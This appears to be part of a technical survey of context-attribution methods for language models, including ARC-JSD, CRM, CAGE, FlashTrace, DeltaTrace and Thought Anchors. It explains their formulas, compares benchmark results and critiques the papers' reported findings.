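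*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether attribution scores can show if an answer came from the documents or from the model's memory. Methods that score whole passages, including leave-one-out, reached an average AUC of 0.59 to 0.67 across six models, where guessing scores 0.50. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the documents gave an AUC of up to 0.70 over a whole sentence and 0.79 at the single token in dispute. A score for the whole sentence probably hides the few words that matter, as the average source share did in partly hallucinated translations.

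## ARC-JSD, and telling retrieved text from memorised knowledge

ARC-JSD (attributing responses to context with the Jensen–Shannon divergence) again uses leave-one-out ablation, removing one context sentence at a time. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Attributing Response to Context* to avoid the surrogate model that ContextCite has to fit for every response. ARC-JSD compares the model's entire probability distributions with and without each sentence, rather than recording only how much less probable the response becomes.

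For each sentence *c<sub>i</sub>* in the context *C*, the method force-decodes the original response *R* without that sentence. At every token it measures how far the distribution has moved from the one with the full context, then adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{|R|} \mathrm{JSD}\big(P(\cdot \mid C, Q, r_{<j}) \,\big\|\, P(\cdot \mid C \setminus c_i, Q, r_{<j})\big)$$

Here *Q* is the question and *r*<sub><*j*</sub> is the response so far. ARC-JSD treats the sentence with the highest score as the most relevant. Like ordinary leave-one-out, it needs *n* + 1 forward passes for a context of *n* sentences.

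### The Jensen–Shannon divergence

PECoRe and MIRAGE compare distributions with the KL divergence, which is awkward for ranking sentences because it has no upper limit and changes when the two distributions are swapped. If a token has a probability of 0.7 with a sentence in the context and one in a billion without it, that token alone adds about 14 nats and can outweigh the rest of the response.

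The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

For any two distributions *P* and *Q*, swapping them leaves *M* and the sum unchanged, so the divergence is symmetric. Because *M* is half *P* and half *Q*, no probability in *P* can be more than twice its counterpart in *M*, and the logarithm of their ratio never exceeds log 2. The same is true of *Q*. The divergence therefore lies between 0 and log 2, which is 0.693 nats or exactly 1 bit.

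In the example of "elles" and "ils", which have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 with the context and the reverse without it, each pronoun's average probability is 0.45. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.147 nats (0.21 bits), compared with 0.63 nats for the KL divergence.

The limit applies to each token, so a ten-token response can score at most 10 bits. One of Li and colleagues' examples exceeds this limit. Gemma 2 2B names the founders of the Burntisland Shipbuilding Company as "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre", and the context sentence that names them scores 41.86. That score would require at least 42 tokens, far more than the four-word answer contains, so the printed scores must be on some other scale, though the ranking may still be correct.

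Li and colleagues also compared the measure with several alternatives, and it gave the best accuracy for the computation required. Their argument against one alternative, total variation distance, is less convincing. They imagine three tokens with probabilities of 0.52, 0.43 and 0.05. Moving 0.05 from the third token to the second leaves the model's top choice unchanged, while moving 0.05 from the first to the second changes it. Total variation distance is the same for both moves. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence does worse on this example, because it is about 0.026 bits for the harmless move and 0.002 bits for the one that changes the top choice.

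The score also has no sign. If a sentence in the context contradicts the answer, removing it may shift the distribution a lot by making the answer more probable. ARC-JSD would then rank that sentence highly, even though its presence made the answer less probable.

### Accuracy and speed

Li and colleagues tested Qwen2 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. They used TyDi QA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The table averages the results over the four models. ContextCite used 256 forward passes throughout.

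| Dataset | Sentences per context | Passes for ARC-JSD | ContextCite accuracy | ARC-JSD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 4.8 | about 6 | 74.9% | 80.6% |
| HotpotQA | 51.1 | about 52 | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| MuSiQue | 93.6 | about 95 | 56.9% | 70.2% |

ARC-JSD did better in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by 4.9 to 17.3 points. Accuracy seems to mean how often the top-ranked sentence contained the evidence. That would make this a test of plausibility, unlike the removal tests that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used for ContextCite.

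Li and colleagues report that ARC-JSD was up to three times as fast as ContextCite, but that speedup depends on giving ContextCite 256 passes. ContextCite did well in earlier tests with 32 to 64 passes, and 32 is fewer than ARC-JSD needs on HotpotQA or MuSiQue. A fair speed comparison would include those settings.

The TyDi QA result is the most informative about why the methods differ. Its contexts are very short, and five sentences allow only 32 different masks. ContextCite's 256 random masks will include nearly all of them, so a shortage of samples can't explain its errors. A more likely explanation is that its weights average over prompts with half the text missing, whereas ARC-JSD always starts from the prompt the model actually received.

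### Which components respond to the context

Li and colleagues also compute the same divergence inside the model. They remove the top-ranked sentence and check which attention heads and feed-forward layers produce a different output. Each outputs a vector, not probabilities, so they use the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate vector, as if that vector came from the last layer, and then the softmax. This gives a probability distribution for every head and feed-forward layer, and the ones whose distributions shift most get the highest scores.

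Most of the high-scoring attention heads were in the upper layers, and the high-scoring feed-forward layers were in the middle and upper parts of the model. When Qwen2 1.5B answered that a mosquito has two wings, the logit lens showed the correct words becoming much more probable after the last few feed-forward layers. Some of these words appeared first in Chinese. Li and colleagues conclude that these layers add memorised knowledge, though a rise in probability doesn't show where the knowledge came from.

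The ARC-JSD paper checks the ranking against a second measure, "semantic gain", which is how much closer a layer moves the model's prediction to the word the model finally writes. This check is weak because it correlates each ranking with the average of the two, which guarantees some agreement. The published Spearman correlations also range from 6.65 to 8.06, although a Spearman correlation can't exceed 1. The decimal point may be misplaced.

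The interventions are better evidence. Disabling the ten highest-scoring heads changed the response distribution by 2.23 on average, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads (with a large spread of 0.76). In Qwen2 1.5B, Li and colleagues also disabled each head and feed-forward layer in turn, and attribution accuracy fell more when they disabled those with higher scores.

In another experiment, they weakened the top five heads and feed-forward layers of Qwen2 7B whenever their semantic gain was negative. They tested this on 200 HotpotQA questions and counted an answer as a hallucination if the context contained the correct answer but the model's answer contradicted it.

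| Qwen2 7B | Hallucinations | Factual F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.4% | 76.1 |
| Top five weakened | 8.2% | 75.9 |
| Random five weakened | 12.7% | 69.4 |

On 200 questions, the improvement amounts to about ten answers.

None of these experiments shows that the components are specific to context, because disabling a head that the model needs for everything would also do damage. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) includes the missing control. After disabling heads chosen by its method, LOCOS, it tests the models on questions that need no document, such as which country Paris belongs to. Retrieval from the context collapsed, while accuracy on the memory questions stayed close to normal. At least some heads therefore seem to be used for retrieving from context rather than for recalling memorised knowledge.

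### When the model has already seen the document

Retrieval systems often search Wikipedia, which language models also train on, so a model's answer may match a retrieved page even when the model produced it from memory, as in the Berlin case. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) named this problem in *The Attribution Blind Spot* and looked for a sign of it in the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. They call their method Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM), after a psychological theory of how people distinguish what they perceived from what they imagined.

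CRM runs the model with and without the document and compares the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. For layer *ℓ*, the signal is

$$\mathrm{LTS}_\ell = \langle h_\ell^{c} - h_\ell^{0},\; v_\ell \rangle$$

where *h<sup>c</sup>* is the hidden state with the document and *h*<sup>0</sup> the one without it. The direction *v<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the one along which these differences vary most, estimated from 100 examples. Each layer thus yields a single number for how far the document moved the hidden state along that direction. A simple classifier takes the numbers from 10 to 23 layers and predicts whether the document was in the training data.

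Yu and colleagues tested nine variants of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 250 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens to continue. They treated the half dating from before March 2017 as seen in training and the half from after February 2018 as unseen.

| Method | Mean AUC over nine models |
|---|---|
| Best measure based on the text's probability | 0.572 |
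| Differences between the two outputs | 0.579 |
| Hidden state for the document alone | 0.762 |
| Size of the hidden-state difference, ignoring direction | 0.812 |
| CRM | 0.836 |

CRM's AUC ranged from 0.708 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 0.951 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The main finding is the contrast with the second row, which suggests that the hidden states contain information nearly absent from the output. For both Llama models, however, the hidden state for the document alone worked better than CRM. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are also inconsistent, with an AUC of 0.778 in the main results and 0.957 in several later comparisons on the same dataset, without a clear explanation.

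A more serious problem is that the tested models came out in 2024, so they had very probably also trained on Wikipedia text from after February 2018. If so, they had seen many of the "unseen" passages, and the classifier may have learned to separate older from newer articles. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels indicate likely rather than verified exposure. They also paired each older passage with the newer one closest in topic, and CRM still reached 0.73 to 0.92 on three models. A difference in topic is therefore a less likely explanation, but this test doesn't establish what the models had seen.

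### Noise in the layers, and the failure on MIMIR

To test whether particular layers carry the signal, Yu and colleagues added random noise to the hidden states of blocks of neighbouring layers. They chose blocks where a single layer had already separated the two groups well, and used the first eight or so layers for comparison.

| Model | Layers with added noise | Largest drop in AUC |
|---|---|---|
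| Llama-3.1-8B | 25–31 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B | 14–22 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 4–8 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 19–23 | 0.05 |
| Comparison blocks | first eight or so | 0.26–0.41 |

Yu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the chosen layers contribute to the signal. But noise had a large effect in only one chosen block, the early layers 4 to 8 of Qwen. Noise in early layers ruined the signal in every model, probably because all later layers depend on them. The experiment also measures how well the classifier works on a disturbed model, not whether the model was writing from memory.

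CRM achieved AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97 on BookMIA, a set of extracts from books inside and outside a known training collection. On MIMIR, another benchmark for detecting training data, its AUCs were only 0.485 to 0.552, no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues explain that the seen and unseen texts in MIMIR come from different kinds of sources, so membership is confounded with domain. They conclude that CRM works only when the seen and unseen texts are otherwise comparable.

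This explanation is strange, because a difference in domain should normally make two groups easier to separate. If the groups in MIMIR are more alike than Yu and colleagues assume, the failure would be a more serious problem for CRM, because it would mean that CRM's success elsewhere depended on differences in date or subject matter. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

Even a perfect version of CRM would not identify the source of a particular answer. A model can read a document that it has also memorised, and an unseen document can repeat facts that the model learned elsewhere. Yu and colleagues say that CRM detects traces of exposure during training and can't certify which source produced a given text. To establish the source, they propose experiments that force the model to use one source or the other, so that the true source is known.

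### Three explanations for a small effect

Ablation has trouble with the same cases. When no sentence scores above 0.02 bits, Li and colleagues suggest reporting that the model used no evidence from the context. They say the model may have answered from memory or the passages may have been irrelevant, but they leave out redundancy. With two interchangeable passages, as in the ContextCite example, ARC-JSD would report "no evidence" for an answer that came entirely from the documents.

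One of the paper's examples may show this. Qwen2 7B was asked for the birth date of the person who was in Ratata, a Swedish pop group. The sentence with Mauro Scocco's birth date scored 18.64, but the one naming him as the group's singer scored 0.11, although the question can't be answered without connecting him to Ratata. Another sentence, about Scocco's solo career "after Ratata", also makes that connection. In a HotpotQA example about a grocery chain, by contrast, the sentences with the two necessary facts scored 6.73 and 6.14.

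A low score can therefore mean that the model did not use the passage, that another passage made it redundant, or that the passage matched what the model had memorised. Further runs can help tell these cases apart. The probabilities in this table, which are for the original answer, are invented.

| Explanation | Full prompt | One passage removed | All passages removed | All passages altered to give another answer |
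|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Read, but agrees with memory | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ignored | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Removing everything identifies redundancy, and altering everything should separate the other two. Real models make both tests harder to interpret than the table suggests.

### Removing or altering all the passages

Sarti and colleagues used the first test when they counted translations that were correct without context. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) applies it to scientific questions, sorting correct answers by whether the model needed no documents, the right documents from the start, or repeated searches. It also measures the opposite effect, the share of questions that a model answers correctly from memory but gets wrong once it starts retrieving:

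$$\mathrm{PSR} = \frac{|\,\text{correct without context} \cap \text{wrong with retrieval}\,|}{|\,\text{correct without context}\,|}$$

Such cases exist because a document can suppress what a model knows. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), even irrelevant text can do this, such as a passage on medieval poetry placed before a question about who directed *The Dark Knight*. The paper cites earlier work in which six models disregarded their memorised answer in more than 60 percent of such cases. A correct answer without documents therefore shows that the model knows the fact, but not that it would have recalled it with documents in the prompt. Replacing the passages with irrelevant ones of similar length would be a better comparison than deleting them.

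The second test is older. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) replaced the answer in the context with a false one and classified the model's behaviour as "parametric" if it still gave the true answer. The model strongly tended to copy from the context instead. Current models seem to almost always do this when given a single source. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of five models followed the altered passage at least 94 percent of the time, including for facts they were most certain of.

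This limits the test's usefulness. If a model nearly always follows an altered passage, the outcome in the last row of the table will rarely occur, whatever the model did with the original passage. A changed answer shows that the model can read the passage and will follow it when it conflicts with memory. When the passage and memory agree, either may be enough to produce the answer, and the model may have relied on memory until the passage contradicted it.

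Altering a document can also make it harder to understand. *MemoReason* (2026) compares questions about real documents with questions about fictitious variants, and models did worse on the variants. Their wrong answers rarely matched the facts in the original document, as we would expect if the models had ignored the variant and recalled what they knew. Memory apparently helped the models reason about familiar people and places without supplying the answer, so neither "from the document" nor "from memory" describes this well.

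Experiments that edit the prompt also need a control, as in the pasting experiments. When Khan and Bhuyan pasted nothing, the four words they had chosen still reappeared in 60 to 74 percent of answers, because the model had written them the first time.

*Quantifying Memorization and Parametric Response Rates in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids editing by estimating reliance on memory from questions that a model answers correctly after retrieving the wrong source. This assumes that the wrong source doesn't contain the right answer. The method applies only to failed searches, so it can't be used for the Berlin case, where retrieval works and the model knows the answer anyway.

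### Separate directions for memory and context

Since outputs can't settle that case, some researchers look for separate internal signals. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) fits two directions to a model's hidden states while it writes an explanation, one for memorised knowledge and one for knowledge from the context. The directions were almost exactly perpendicular, and each stayed nearly the same when estimated from different samples of the data. The context direction became more active as the prompt supplied more evidence, and both directions were strongly active with the fullest context. Memory and context may therefore support each other, in which case an answer can't be correctly attributed to just one of them.

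*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) goes further by intervening on the model's activations. It uses prompts where the context and the model's memory give different answers, and replaces the activations in one subspace (a group of directions) at a time with those from other prompts. Different subspaces affected the two kinds of answer. The paper warns against concluding that one subspace contains the document's facts and another the memorised ones. For instance, a subspace that affects the context-based answer might only register that a name appears twice in the prompt, which could be enough to make the model copy it.

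## Tracing the prompt's influence through a reasoning chain

ContextCite can miss the source of a statement that follows from the model's own earlier words. This problem is very common with models that reason before they answer, because the reasoning chain, which can be thousands of tokens long, often contains everything needed to produce the answer.

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes with 8 pens in each and sells 30 pens. Asked how many pens are left, the model writes "12 × 8 = 96. 96 − 30 = 66." and then answers "66". An analyst deletes "with 8 pens in each" from the prompt, keeps the chain and force-decodes the answer. The probability of "66" hardly changes, because the chain already ends with that number. By this test, the number of pens per box wrongly appears to have had no influence on the answer.

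### How a reasoning chain differs from retrieved text

When the model writes its answer, the reasoning chain is context in much the same way as a retrieved passage. Unlike a retrieved passage, though, the chain itself depends on the prompt. If *x* is the prompt, *z* a possible chain and *y* the answer, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

Deleting part of the prompt can change how likely the model is to write each chain, *P*(*z* | *x*), and how likely the answer is after that chain, *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*). Forced decoding with a fixed chain measures only the change in *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*). Measuring both requires sampling many new chains from the shortened prompt. This takes far more computation, and the new chains may solve the problem differently, in which case they don't explain the original chain.

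A compromise is to force-decode the chain and the answer together. Without "with 8 pens in each", the step "12 × 8 = 96" becomes much less probable, so the phrase gets a high score. But a passage that led the model into a digression would also get a high score, even if the digression had no effect on the answer.

Removing parts of the chain is difficult too. Without its first step, the chain about the pens begins with "96 − 30 = 66", which the model would be unlikely to write because the 96 is unexplained. If the answer stays just as probable, the model may have multiplied 12 by 8 internally, using the numbers in the prompt, without needing the written step.

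Asking the model what it used isn't enough, because its account can be wrong. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) examines models that end their response with a list of the external information they relied on. It counts an omission when the model leaves out a piece of information that influenced the answer, and a false attribution when the model lists one that had no influence.

### Keeping the scores on generated text

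Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence through the chain with CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). CAGE can use any base attribution method that scores the influence of every preceding token on a generated token. This method gives a row of scores *s*<sub>*t*,1</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*,2</sub> and so on for each generated token *t*.

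The usual procedure, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution, adds up the rows for the part of the output *O* that one wants to explain:

$$a_j = \sum_{t \in O} s_{t,j} \quad \text{for every prompt token } j$$

It discards the scores on generated tokens. CAGE keeps them and builds a graph in which every token of the prompt and the response is a node. An edge from one token to another has a weight that measures influence, and the weights have to satisfy two constraints. Edges lead only from earlier tokens to later generated ones, and the weights of the edges arriving at each generated token are non-negative and add up to 1. CAGE therefore sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum:

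$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\max(s_{t,j},\, 0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{t,k},\, 0)}$$

Suppose an answer token draws 0.1 on part A of the prompt, 0.1 on part B and 0.8 on a reasoning token. The reasoning token draws 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B. Row attribution discards the 0.8, which leaves A and B with 0.1 each, so they look equally important. CAGE multiplies the weights along each path from the prompt to the answer, then adds up the paths:

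$$\text{A: } 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.82 \qquad \text{B: } 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

ALTI+ combines the layers of a translation model in the same way. A long chain has far too many paths to list, but matrix algebra can add them all up at once:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Here *A* is the matrix of edge weights and *I* is the identity matrix. *A*² contains the paths with one token in between, *A*³ those with two, and so on. The series ends because every path must move forward through the text. Each generated token's row in *Y* gives its total dependence on each part of the prompt, and these scores always add up to 1. To explain several tokens, CAGE adds their rows.

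Walker and Ewetz also give a formula for a single token. As written, it covers only paths with at most one token in between, so it disagrees with the matrix formula for longer chains. Their experiments use sentences instead of tokens as nodes, which makes the graph much smaller.

Other researchers use "attribution graph" for something different. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), each node is a token's state at one layer, so the graph describes computation inside the model. A CAGE graph has one node per token or sentence and does not represent layers.

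### Experiments with CAGE

Walker and Ewetz tested Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They used three tasks:

- Facts: the prompt contains nine claims from Wikipedia and the response lists three of them. The researchers explain two of the three.
- Math: simple word problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences.
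- MoreHopQA: questions that need several steps. One asks for the number of letters between the first and last letters of a film director's first name.

They combined CAGE with five base methods. One replaces a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and measures the drop in log-probability. Context length probing (CLP) makes the same replacement but measures the KL divergence. ReAGent replaces text with another model's predictions, so the input still looks natural. The other two are integrated gradients and integrated gradients multiplied by attention weights.

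To measure faithfulness, they removed prompt sentences one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and recorded the probability of the original output after each removal. RISE is the area under the resulting curve. Lower is better because it means the probability fell early, when the highest-scoring sentences were removed. The table gives the RISE scores for Qwen 3 8B.

| Base method | MoreHopQA, row attribution | MoreHopQA, CAGE | Math, row attribution | Math, CAGE |
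|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence ablation | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.154 |
| ReAGent | 0.307 | 0.233 | 0.202 | 0.149 |
| CLP | 0.249 | 0.236 | 0.161 | 0.158 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.383 | 0.369 | 0.223 | 0.218 |

CAGE lowered the score by 21 to 26 percent for sentence ablation and ReAGent, but by only 2 to 9 percent for the other three methods. A second measure, MAS, adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores don't match the drops in probability. Across all models, tasks and both measures, CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons. The average gain was 16 percent on Math and 11 percent on the other two tasks.

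Walker and Ewetz don't specify whether "the original output" includes the reasoning chain or only the answer. If it is only the answer, and the chain stays fixed, the test measures direct influence and should favour methods that ignore the chain. CAGE's lead is easier to understand if the probability covers the chain as well. In that case, the test shows that CAGE finds the sentences that influenced the whole response, which is not quite the same as finding those that influenced the answer.

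The paper's abstract mentions average gains in faithfulness of up to 40 percent, but this figure comes from a different measure, attribution coverage on Math. Coverage measures plausibility because it is the proportion of useful sentences that receive a reasonable share of the total score, defined as between 0.5/*n* and 1.5/*n* for *n* useful sentences.

Coverage is also a lenient measure. In one of the paper's examples, useful sentences alternate with distractors. If such a prompt has four useful sentences and three distractors, the accepted range is 0.125 to 0.375. Giving all seven sentences the same score, 0.143, achieves perfect coverage without using any information about the model. The best average coverage in the experiments was 0.635. CAGE's improvement might therefore come partly from spreading the scores more evenly.

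One of the Facts examples has a similar ambiguity. The model listed claims 2, 3 and 5, and the researchers asked for an explanation of the last two. CAGE also gave weight to claim 2, which row attribution ignored. Walker and Ewetz think this shows that the model kept track of the claims it had already used. But CAGE would give claim 2 some weight if the first item in the list had influenced the later ones for any reason, such as its formatting.

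### When shares don't multiply

CAGE's main assumption is that the answer draws on a reasoning token's sources in the same proportions as the token did. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.9 in the formatting example is correct only if this holds. Suppose a reasoning step reads "Anna has 12 apples and Ben has 5 pears", and gets 0.5 of its influence from a sentence about Anna and 0.5 from one about Ben. If the answer uses only the number of apples, the sentence about Ben should get no credit through this step, but CAGE gives it half of the step's influence on the answer. Smaller nodes would reduce the problem, because "12" and "5" would have separate scores, but Walker and Ewetz chose sentences to save computation.

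Like other methods that divide a fixed total among the input tokens, CAGE gives no share to the model's memorised knowledge, so it traces even a step the model produced from memory back to the prompt.

Like ALTI+, CAGE discards negative influence. Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that it can matter, but found that negative scores made the totals unstable. In one example, the signs flipped repeatedly along the paths and important sentences lost their scores.

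Their test on 100 questions doesn't fully support their conclusion that dropping either requirement, non-negative scores or rows that add up to 1, consistently makes the results worse. With sentence ablation on Qwen 3 8B, dropping the row-sum requirement worsened RISE from 0.186 to 0.212. With attention multiplied by integrated gradients, dropping it improved RISE slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346.

Errors can also build up over a long chain. If each link in a ten-link path is estimated as 10 percent too strong, the path's estimated strength is about 2.6 times its true strength. Each step's prompt scores are also a weighted average of its direct scores and the scores of earlier steps, and repeated averaging could make the explanations of different steps look increasingly alike. The tasks above don't test this because they need only short chains.

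One remedy is to give longer paths less weight. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, do this in VTRACE, a method for models that process both images and text:

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

The matrix *W* contains the direct influence of each token on each later one. If γ = 1 and each generated token's weights add up to 1, this is the same sum as CAGE's. With γ = 0.5, part A in the earlier example gets 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.23 and part B gets 0.07, so A's share falls from 82 to 77 percent. Yuan and colleagues scale the weights by the largest one and don't require each token's weights to add up to 1.

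They also give an example of why weak paths can matter. In an image divided into 176 patches, the evidence for an answer was a police officer's cap, which covered one patch. Direct attribution ranked that patch 164th, and following only the strongest path ranked it 51st. Adding up all the paths, including those through words such as "wearing" and "badge", ranked it 2nd.

*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) traces how attention flows towards the answer. It warns that very long contexts may produce noisier graphs, and suggests adapting the procedure for contexts of 16,000 tokens or more.

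### FlashTrace: attributing many tokens at once

CAGE needs scores for every generated token or sentence, not just for the answer. This is manageable with sentence ablation, because one forward pass without a given sentence gives the probabilities of all later sentences. Gradient methods have to treat each generated token separately. With 20 steps of integrated gradients per token, a 5,000-token response would need 100,000 backward passes. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, put the time for attributing such a response at more than ten hours.

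Their method, FlashTrace, builds on ALTI's measure of how close one token's contribution is to the resulting vector. Instead of scoring a source token's contribution to each output token separately, it adds up the contributions to a whole span *S* first. A source token *j* contributes its value vector **v**<sub>*j*</sub> multiplied by an attention weight α<sub>*ij*</sub>, and the vector is the same for every output token *i*. It can therefore come out of the sum:

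$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\, \mathbf{v}_j = \mathbf{v}_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

FlashTrace computes the vector once and adds up only the attention weights, which are single numbers. For a span of 5,000 tokens it took less than 20 seconds. Information Flow Routes (IFR), a method that Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita developed from ALTI in 2024, took more than 38 minutes.

To follow influence through the chain, FlashTrace first attributes the answer to the prompt and the reasoning tokens. It then treats the whole chain as the next target, with each reasoning token weighted by the score it has just received. If *ρ* is the share of the scores that landed on the chain, the total for the prompt after one such hop is

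$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho\, w^{(1)}$$

where *w*<sup>(0)</sup> and *w*<sup>(1)</sup> are the prompt scores from the two rounds. In the example with parts A and B, *ρ* is 0.8 and the result is again 0.82 and 0.18. In a longer chain, some of the second round's scores land on earlier reasoning tokens. One hop leaves these unexplained, whereas CAGE follows them all the way to the prompt.

Pan and colleagues motivate the extra hop with an experiment on a single example, in which reasoning tokens received about 80 percent of the attribution for an answer, and over 90 percent when the chain was longer. The share of the relevant prompt tokens among the top-ranked tokens fell from 26 percent to less than 10 percent.

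Their larger experiment on MoreHopQA doesn't show that the hop helps. RISE was 0.127 with no hops, 0.128 with one, 0.130 with two and 0.133 with three. The paper nevertheless describes the improvement from one hop as significant. MAS improved slightly, from 0.209 to 0.205, but returned to 0.209 with three hops.

A slower version, which traces each reasoning token separately with IFR, lowered RISE to 0.116, compared with 0.146 for ordinary IFR, which ignores the chain. So following the chain may well help when each token has its own scores, and merging the tokens into one target may lose that benefit. The slower version took 11.2 seconds per example, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace, a much smaller difference than for spans of 5,000 tokens.

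### DeltaTrace and negative scores

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original prompt and once with end-of-sequence tokens in place of the words whose influence is being measured. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those words in a single backward pass through the network, instead of multiplying shares along paths between tokens. The words' scores add up to the measured difference, and they can be negative.

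The difficulty is that many quantities inside the model change at the same time. Suppose that masking the prompt changes an attention weight from 0.6 to 0.2 and the value it multiplies from 4 to 1. Their product falls from 2.4 to 0.2, a difference of 2.2. An ordinary gradient at the original values would predict 0.6 × 3 + 4 × 0.4 = 3.4, which is too much. DeltaTrace uses the average of each quantity over the two runs:

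$$0.4 \times 3 + 2.5 \times 0.4 = 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2$$

The change in the value thus gets 1.2 and the change in the weight 1.0. As with relevance propagation, the shares can be wrong even when their total is correct.

The next table compares RISE scores for Qwen3-8B on the examples that Pan and colleagues collected. MATH is a set of competition problems, much harder than the word problems in the CAGE experiments.

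| Method | MoreHopQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.286 | 0.368 |
| Sentence ablation | 0.249 | 0.380 |
| IFR | 0.146 | 0.354 |
| FlashTrace | 0.128 | 0.348 |
| DeltaTrace | 0.070 | 0.232 |

DeltaTrace did best on both, and on 10 of 13 tasks overall. It was about as fast as FlashTrace with one hop, taking 11.4 seconds rather than 12.2 for 16 examples, and it used slightly less memory. However, the comparison favours DeltaTrace. The test measures the probability of the chain and the answer together, which is exactly the quantity DeltaTrace explains, while FlashTrace starts from the answer alone.

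CAGE is not in the table because its published scores come from removing whole sentences, so they aren't comparable. The most similar method in the table is the version of IFR that traces each reasoning token. It scores 0.116 on MoreHopQA, between FlashTrace and DeltaTrace.

In the comparison on another task, DeltaTrace also explains only the answer. The prompt contains variable assignments scattered through irrelevant text, and the model has to follow them. For instance, one assignment sets X1 to a number and another sets X2 to X1. Both papers report how many of the relevant tokens each method ranked in its top 10 percent, here for the version with two assignments per chain and three parallel chains.

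| Method | Pan and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | 14% | 81% |
| AttnLRP | 21% | 83% |
| FlashTrace | 70% | 72% |
| DeltaTrace | – | 94% |

Pan and colleagues ranked all the tokens in the prompt, whereas Liang and colleagues measured recovery only within the passage that contains the assignments. IFR and AttnLRP probably gave many of their highest scores to the question or the instructions, which counted against them in Pan and colleagues' original test. Within the passage, IFR and AttnLRP recovered more of the evidence than FlashTrace, even though FlashTrace used three hops to trace influence back through the chain and the other two methods do not trace it back.

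## Which reasoning steps influence the answer: Thought Anchors and AttriCoT

CAGE, FlashTrace and DeltaTrace explain a response in terms of its prompt. An analyst may instead want to know which reasoning steps led to the answer, for instance to find where a solution went wrong. This requires scoring the steps of the chain.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) proposes three methods for finding which reasoning steps influence the answer, each of which treats a sentence as one step. A thought anchor is a sentence with an unusually large influence on the rest of the chain. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which needs far less computation but measures something different.

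### Resampling from a chosen sentence

A simple way to score a sentence is to stop the chain just before and just after it, make the model answer immediately, and compare the answers. Bogdan and colleagues tried this and found that it can miss the influence of early sentences. If the model can't answer correctly until a late calculation, its forced answers are wrong at every earlier point, so none of the earlier sentences seems to matter.

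The main method in Thought Anchors therefore lets the model finish its reasoning. To score sentence *S<sub>i</sub>*, it keeps the text before *S<sub>i</sub>* and has the model continue from there 100 times. The model samples its tokens at random, so each continuation starts with a new sentence *T<sub>i</sub>* and reaches its own answer. The method compares these answers with those from 100 continuations that keep *S<sub>i</sub>*.

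Often *T<sub>i</sub>* is just *S<sub>i</sub>* in other words, and such a continuation reveals little about what would happen without *S<sub>i</sub>*. A small embedding model turns both sentences into vectors, and the method keeps only the continuations where their cosine similarity is below 0.8. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers:

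$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_i \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \big\|\ p(A_i)\,\big]$$

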